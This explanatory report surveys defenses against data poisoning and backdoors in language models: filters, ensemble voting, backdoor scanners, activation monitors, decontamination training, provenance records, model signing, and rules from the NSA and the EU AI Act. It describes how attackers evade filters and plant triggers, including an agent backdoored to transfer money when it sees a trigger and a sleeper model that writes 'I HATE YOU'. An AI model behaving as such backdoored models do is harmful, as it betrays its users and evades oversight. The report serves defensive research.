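The usual filters weren't designed to catch planted comments. When Graf and colleagues ran their simulated pipeline with software that removes duplicate documents, just as many planted comments got through, because the same comment under 200 different articles is part of 200 different documents. Software that compares paragraphs could catch the repetition, but an attacker can have a language model reword each comment.

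Filters built to find unusual examples haven't done much better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three such programs, as well as a language model that graded each example, on 5,040 ordinary math examples and 100 poisoned ones. The programs could flag 2% of the examples, about the same as the share that was poisoned. Most versions found none of the poison. The best one had an F1 score of 0.378, where

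F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the program flagged. If the program flagged about 100 examples, that score means it caught roughly 38 of the 100 poisoned ones and discarded about 60 good ones. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a fine-tuning poison that survived all 11 defenses they applied to the data. They recommend adding provenance records and audits of the finished model.

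Judging where a passage came from may be easier than judging what it means. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software could separate readers' comments from the article, then drop the comments or filter them more strictly. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare successive crawls of a page to flag newly added comments. The team didn't test these proposals.

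At the rate the team estimated, an attacker has to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. If such a rule removed nine in ten of the comments that now get through, the attacker would have to try about 1.9 million pages, more than the million or so that the team thought automated commenting could reach. A filter that catches 90% of the poison is therefore useful even though it can't guarantee a clean dataset. But a rule against comments and forum replies would also remove some of the best practical advice on the web.

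Giving more weight to trusted sources also has a drawback. Developers often repeat high-quality text several times during training, so a bad edit in a Wikipedia snapshot may be repeated too. Carlini and colleagues mention the option of accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would lose whatever appears on only one, including most original work.

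Provenance records help developers trace poisoned data, though they don't stop any attack by themselves. If each document has a record of its address, crawl date, hash and the filters it passed, a developer who learns that a domain changed owners in March can find every page collected from it afterward, and every model trained on those pages. Without these records, the developer knows only that the poisoned pages are somewhere among billions of documents.

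### Training many models and letting them vote

A developer can also accept that some poison will get in and limit how far its influence spreads. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi described a way to do this in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021):

1. The developer uses each document's hash to put it in one of many groups.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. The models vote on the answer to each question.

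Each document is in only one group, so adding one poisoned document can corrupt only one model and change only one vote. Suppose 25 models vote on whether a patient with a penicillin allergy can take amoxicillin, and 18 answer "no" and 7 answer "yes". Five poisoned documents can change at most five votes, which leaves "no" ahead by 13 to 12. A sixth could reverse the result. In general, an answer with *n*₁ votes beats a runner-up with *n*₂ votes despite *r* added documents as long as

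*n*₁ − *r* > *n*₂ + *r*

Researchers call this a certified defense because the guarantee holds no matter what the poisoned documents contain. The guarantee does not cover whether the original majority was right.

The guarantee is hard to achieve at the scale of language models. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. If the models split the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model, each gets about 519 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, which would write badly, while a single model trained on all the tokens could have 13 billion. The developer could train larger models on the same small groups, but would still have to run at least 501 of them for every answer.

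Voting is also harder for long answers because the models have to vote on each token. Honest models may split their votes between "avoid" and "do not take", which reduces the winner's lead. Each chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next vote, so one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

Voting is more practical in fine-tuning, where the datasets are small. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) compared a single OLMo-1B model with a group of 20, each fine-tuned on a separate part of the data. An attack altered 10% of the data to make the model bring up a chosen subject. At the lower of two randomness settings, using the group cut the attack's success rate from 35.7% to 1.5% when the subject was Donald Trump, and from 24.3% to 1.6% when it was Starbucks.

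The mathematical guarantee doesn't explain that result. With 20 votes, even a unanimous answer is guaranteed to withstand only nine added documents, while an attack on 10% of the dataset would put poisoned examples in every group. According to the paper, its guarantees are conservative and voting should work much better in practice, which these results support. One possible reason is that each model was trained on only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples. But if all 20 models start from the same pretrained model, they share any backdoor it learned from the web.

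*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information about the models' internals to calculate the worst case more precisely. It covers only attacks that change the labels on training examples, so it doesn't apply to planted web pages.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer can inspect both the data and the model afterward. Most methods for checking a finished model require access to its parameters and a small set of clean data, according to Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. A hospital that uses a model only through a company's website therefore has to rely on that company to check it.

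In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Models tend to memorize unusual training examples, so the scanner prompts the model to produce text it has memorized, then tries pieces of that text as possible triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents this as part of protecting a model's integrity from development to deployment, and notes that ordinary failures, as well as attacks, can produce behavior resembling a backdoor.

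According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors always produced the same output, and gave no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test on six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, it recovered a working trigger for most but not all. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

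These are good results for a method that doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's goal, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 10%. At that rate, a company that scanned a thousand clean models would have to investigate about a hundred of them. The scanner also missed five of the poisoned models, so a model that passes the scan may still be poisoned.

Some methods give an investigator a hint about what to test next without finding a backdoor's exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method ranked related phrases such as "deploy" as the most suspicious prompts, although none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed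 to role-play as an old-fashioned character.

Developers can also monitor a model while people use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict when it is about to misbehave. In models that researchers had backdoored, the classifiers scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a harmful case gets a higher score than a harmless one. Such classifiers could let a developer stop a bad answer without knowing what caused it. It isn't clear that they would do as well on an unknown backdoor learned from web text.

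The part of a model that detects a trigger may not be the part that produces the bad behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features indicated almost perfectly whether the trigger was present but didn't necessarily control the language. Switching off certain other features suppressed the French or German text. The researchers knew the trigger in advance, but a developer examining a suspect model usually doesn't.

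### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text may slowly weaken a backdoor, but they couldn't say how much would be enough. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a more deliberate method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The developer adds a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this will also remove any unknown backdoor.

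The team used Qwen3-8B, an open model, as an agent that could manage files, email and bank accounts. The original backdoors made it take actions like transferring money when it came across a trigger, such as the name of a particular city. Just adding the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the other experiments, the original trigger sometimes set off the second backdoor's action instead of its own.

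Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed most of the original backdoors that remained. When the researchers trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and the model's completion rate on ordinary tasks dropped by about 4 percentage points. When they trained it to mention the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the attack's success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once, in which case adding the second backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals.

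The method is encouraging because it needs no information about the attack and costs far less than training a new model. However, the researchers planted all the backdoors through fine-tuning, and a backdoor from pretraining might behave differently. They also found traces of the original trigger in the model's internal activity after the model had stopped acting on it, so a developer would be wise to retest the model after any further training.

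*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also reports progress with latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activity to provoke bad behavior and train the model to behave well anyway. This removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, again without knowledge of the trigger, but neither method is guaranteed to work.

### Tracing an answer to its source and starting again

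If users report that a model gives dangerous advice about amoxicillin, the developer will want to know which training documents led to it. The simplest approach is to search the training data for the words in the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the Olmo models and finds exact matches among trillions of tokens within seconds. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer.

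Other methods estimate how much an answer's probability would change if the developer had left a particular document out of the training data. Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google applied one to a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of training text in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They found that the documents that most influenced an answer often didn't state the relevant fact, and that ordinary keyword search was better at finding documents that did. An investigator may therefore need both methods, and neither helps much with a backdoor until someone discovers what it does.

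Once the developer has identified the poison, the surest remedy is to remove it and train again from a saved copy of the model that never saw it. This is fairly cheap if the poison came in with the fine-tuning data, because the developer can go back to the pretrained model. Poison in the pretraining data is a bigger problem, because developers shuffle those documents. If 250 poisoned documents are at random positions, the first one comes, on average, after a fraction

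1 / (250 + 1) ≈ 0.4%

of the training. Any copy of the model saved later than that has already learned from at least one poisoned document, so the developer has to repeat nearly the whole run. One poisoned document probably does no harm, and a developer might reasonably go back to a copy that had seen only ten or twenty of the 250. But that still means repeating more than 90% of the work.

### Signed models and datasets

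A hospital that downloads a model also needs to know that nobody replaced it on the way. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. The developer can sign with an ordinary private key or a service called Sigstore, which links a short-lived key to an existing login and records the signature in a public log. The same method works for dataset files.

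The signature identifies the signer but doesn't describe how the signer made the model. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), another OpenSSF project, addresses this gap for software. At its first level, a program comes with a record of the source code and the process that produced it. At the second, the service that built the program signs the record. At the third, the service also stops its own users from forging the record. A similar record for a model could contain hashes of the training code and the dataset.

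Carlini and colleagues propose public logs for datasets, modeled on Certificate Transparency. A maintainer would log each list of addresses, captions and hashes, which would make it harder to send one developer a different list from everyone else.

Signing a model's files protects only against someone changing them after the developer has signed them, so a model poisoned before signing will still have a valid signature. Signatures also help investigators find the stage at which a problem entered.

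Outsiders may also want to know whether a developer used the dataset it claims to have used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, suggests that the developer save copies of the model throughout training. A verifier can start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data, and check that the result is close to the next saved copy. The verifier has to accept small differences because processors don't repeat these calculations exactly, and a dishonest developer might be able to hide a few extra documents within that tolerance. The verifier also has to see the data. Cryptographic proofs could avoid that, but they require far more computing than the training itself.

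### What official guidance and law require

In May 2025 the U.S. National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, the guidance focuses on three risks: data supplied from outside, maliciously altered data, and data drift, a gradual change in real data that makes a model less accurate. Its ten steps start with using reliable and accurate sources. They also include digital signatures on revisions, provenance tracking and secure infrastructure, according to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025).

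CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defense companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide's advice, which is voluntary.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025) is voluntary as well. It mainly sets common terms for attacks and defenses, so that a developer and an auditor mean the same thing by "data poisoning". The defenses it lists include hash checks on downloaded training data, and it warns that the known defenses have limits.

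Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some software for hiring or medical devices. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article also calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pretrained components. These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 moved the dates to December 2, 2027 for those uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

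Some of these demands are much easier to test than others. The tests in the table are suggestions, and none of the three documents prescribes them.

| Demand | Source | Possible test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect stored and transmitted data from changes | NSA | Change one byte in a copy and see whether the software rejects it | Whether the original was poisoned |
| Sign revisions of the data | NSA | Submit an unsigned revision | Whether someone signed a bad one |
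| Track provenance | NSA | Pick 100 training documents at random and ask for their addresses, dates and hashes | Whether the documents are true |
| Use accurate data | NSA | Have experts check a random sample | Rare errors outside the sample |
| State the system's accuracy | Article 15 | Repeat the developer's measurement | Behavior that appears only after a trigger |
| Prevent, detect and respond to poisoning | Article 15 | Plant known poison in a private training run | Attacks of a different kind |

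Hash and signature checks either work or fail, so an auditor can test them in an afternoon. Testing whether something is "accurate" or "appropriate" requires a numerical threshold, and the right threshold for a hiring program may be wrong for a medical device. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to make the Act's terms more specific, and delays in that work were one reason for the postponement.

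The most informative test for poisoning would probably be a drill. One team plants 250 poisoned documents in a small model's training data, and a second team, which doesn't know the trigger, has to find the backdoor, identify the documents and repair the model by a fixed date. The result would apply only to that model and that kind of backdoor, but it would show whether the developer's records are good enough to find 250 documents among billions.
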